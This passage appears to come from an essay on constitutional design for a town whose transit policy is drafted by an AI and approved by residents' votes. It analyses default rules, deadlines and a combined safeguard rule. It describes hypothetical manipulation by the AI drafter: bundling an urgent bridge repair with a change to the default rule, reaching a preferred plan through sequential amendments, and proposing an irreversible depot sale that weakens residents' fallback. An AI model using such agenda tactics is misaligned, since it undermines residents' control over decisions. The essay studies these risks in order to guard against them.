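The town also needs to prevent later bargains over the default rule. Scharpf writes that West Germany's federal government needed the states' agreement to deal with unemployment and inflation in the 1970s. The states compromised on policy in return for money and lasting control, and the federal share of total revenue fell from 53 percent in 1970 to 48 percent in 1983. Similarly, an AI drafter could combine an urgent bridge repair with a small change to the default rule, and residents who needed the bridge might accept a permanent loss of bargaining power.

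A reform can also change a voting rule without openly amending the constitution. *The Reverse Majority Voting under the ‘Six Pack’* examines whether the EU's treaties allow the Council to treat a failure to object as approval. A town's founding rules should state explicitly whether a failure to object counts as approval, because changing that rule can matter as much as changing the default itself.

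A separate vote on the default rule also needs a default. Oregon's voters kept a bad default rule for years because they rejected several proposed replacements. No procedure removes this problem completely, so the town's initial rule matters a great deal.

### Do urgent decisions need a harsh deadline?

The threat of a shutdown can make human politicians settle sooner, which helps when a decision cannot wait. But if an AI drafts the policy, the threat would put pressure only on the residents.

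The town could instead put the deadline on the AI's right to draft, so that the elected council would write the next plan if the AI had not won approval for one by a certain date. If the decisive voter expected the council to pass 105, after a delay as bad for her as a quality loss of 100, she would reject any AI draft above about 111. This deadline strengthens her position, unlike a shutdown, which weakens it.

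This default would work poorly if the council could not write a competent plan, or wanted higher spending than the AI did. The town would also need an emergency service for decisions that could not wait for the council. But emergency action seldom requires a permanent policy. For example, workers can close a damaged bridge before anyone decides where its replacement should go.

### A combined rule

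A town could combine the better defaults in one rule:

1. Before the AI drafts anything, and every eight years afterwards, residents choose a reference policy. They set its budget by the median ballot and choose its routes and hours from at least three designs by other drafters.
2. An approved policy lasts four years, and amendments do not extend that period. If voters have not renewed it by then, it continues for six months while the town prepares, and the reference policy then takes over.
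3. A maintenance department that the drafter does not control looks after the current service, adjusts the reference budget for rising costs, and keeps the reference policy ready to use.
4. The AI may put one draft to a vote each year. After two defeats in a row, the council writes the next draft.
5. A draft needs a majority of the votes cast, and silence never counts as a yes. Workers may still make urgent repairs without a vote.
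6. If an inspector finds that the town cannot carry out the default, the emergency service runs for 60 days. The council may extend it, but nobody may hold a vote on a permanent policy until the emergency ends.
7. Only a separate vote, on a text that the AI did not write, can change this rule. A change takes effect two years later.

If the reference policy stays at 100 with a quality loss of 100, the drafter can win at most 110 at each renewal. The rule also limits the damage in the example of the four bus plans, where the AI could use three votes to replace plan Z with plan W. If Z is the reference policy, the AI might still reach W through yearly amendments, but W would then have to beat Z in a direct vote at the next renewal, and all three neighbourhoods prefer Z.

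### Where the combined rule fails

The reference policy becomes a poor default if residents' wishes change quickly. Suppose a new housing estate raises the decisive voter's ideal from 100 to 130 before the next median ballot. The drafter can then pass 160 if the default is the reference policy of 100, but only 140 if the default is the last approved policy of 120. Holding median ballots more often would reduce this problem but would cost more and require more effort from voters.

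The reference policy leaves out services that began after the last ballot. If the town started a night bus for hospital staff three years ago, going back to the old network would end it. The AI could combine the night bus with its own preferred spending, and the hospital staff would face almost the same choice as under a sunset clause. The town could add new services to the reference policy when it approved them, but then the AI could also get some of its earlier gains into the default.

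The rule also depends on people it does not fully control. A maintenance department could exaggerate the cost of going back to the reference policy. An inspector could declare an emergency too readily, which would suspend votes and leave the council in charge for months. Courts could review both decisions, though judges may know little about buses. A small town might find the arrangement too expensive and prefer to continue its last policy with upkeep, which works nearly as well while that policy remains close to what residents want.

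Irreversible drafts are harder to deal with. The AI could propose selling the bus depot to pay for cheaper fares, and residents might approve because they like the fares. Without the depot, the town could no longer return to its reference policy, so the AI would have worsened the default through a vote that it won fairly. The town could require such a draft to set aside enough money to replace the depot, but money cannot replace a historic bridge or a park that has become a housing estate. Before voting on a draft like that, the town would need to choose a new reference policy that could still work after a yes vote.
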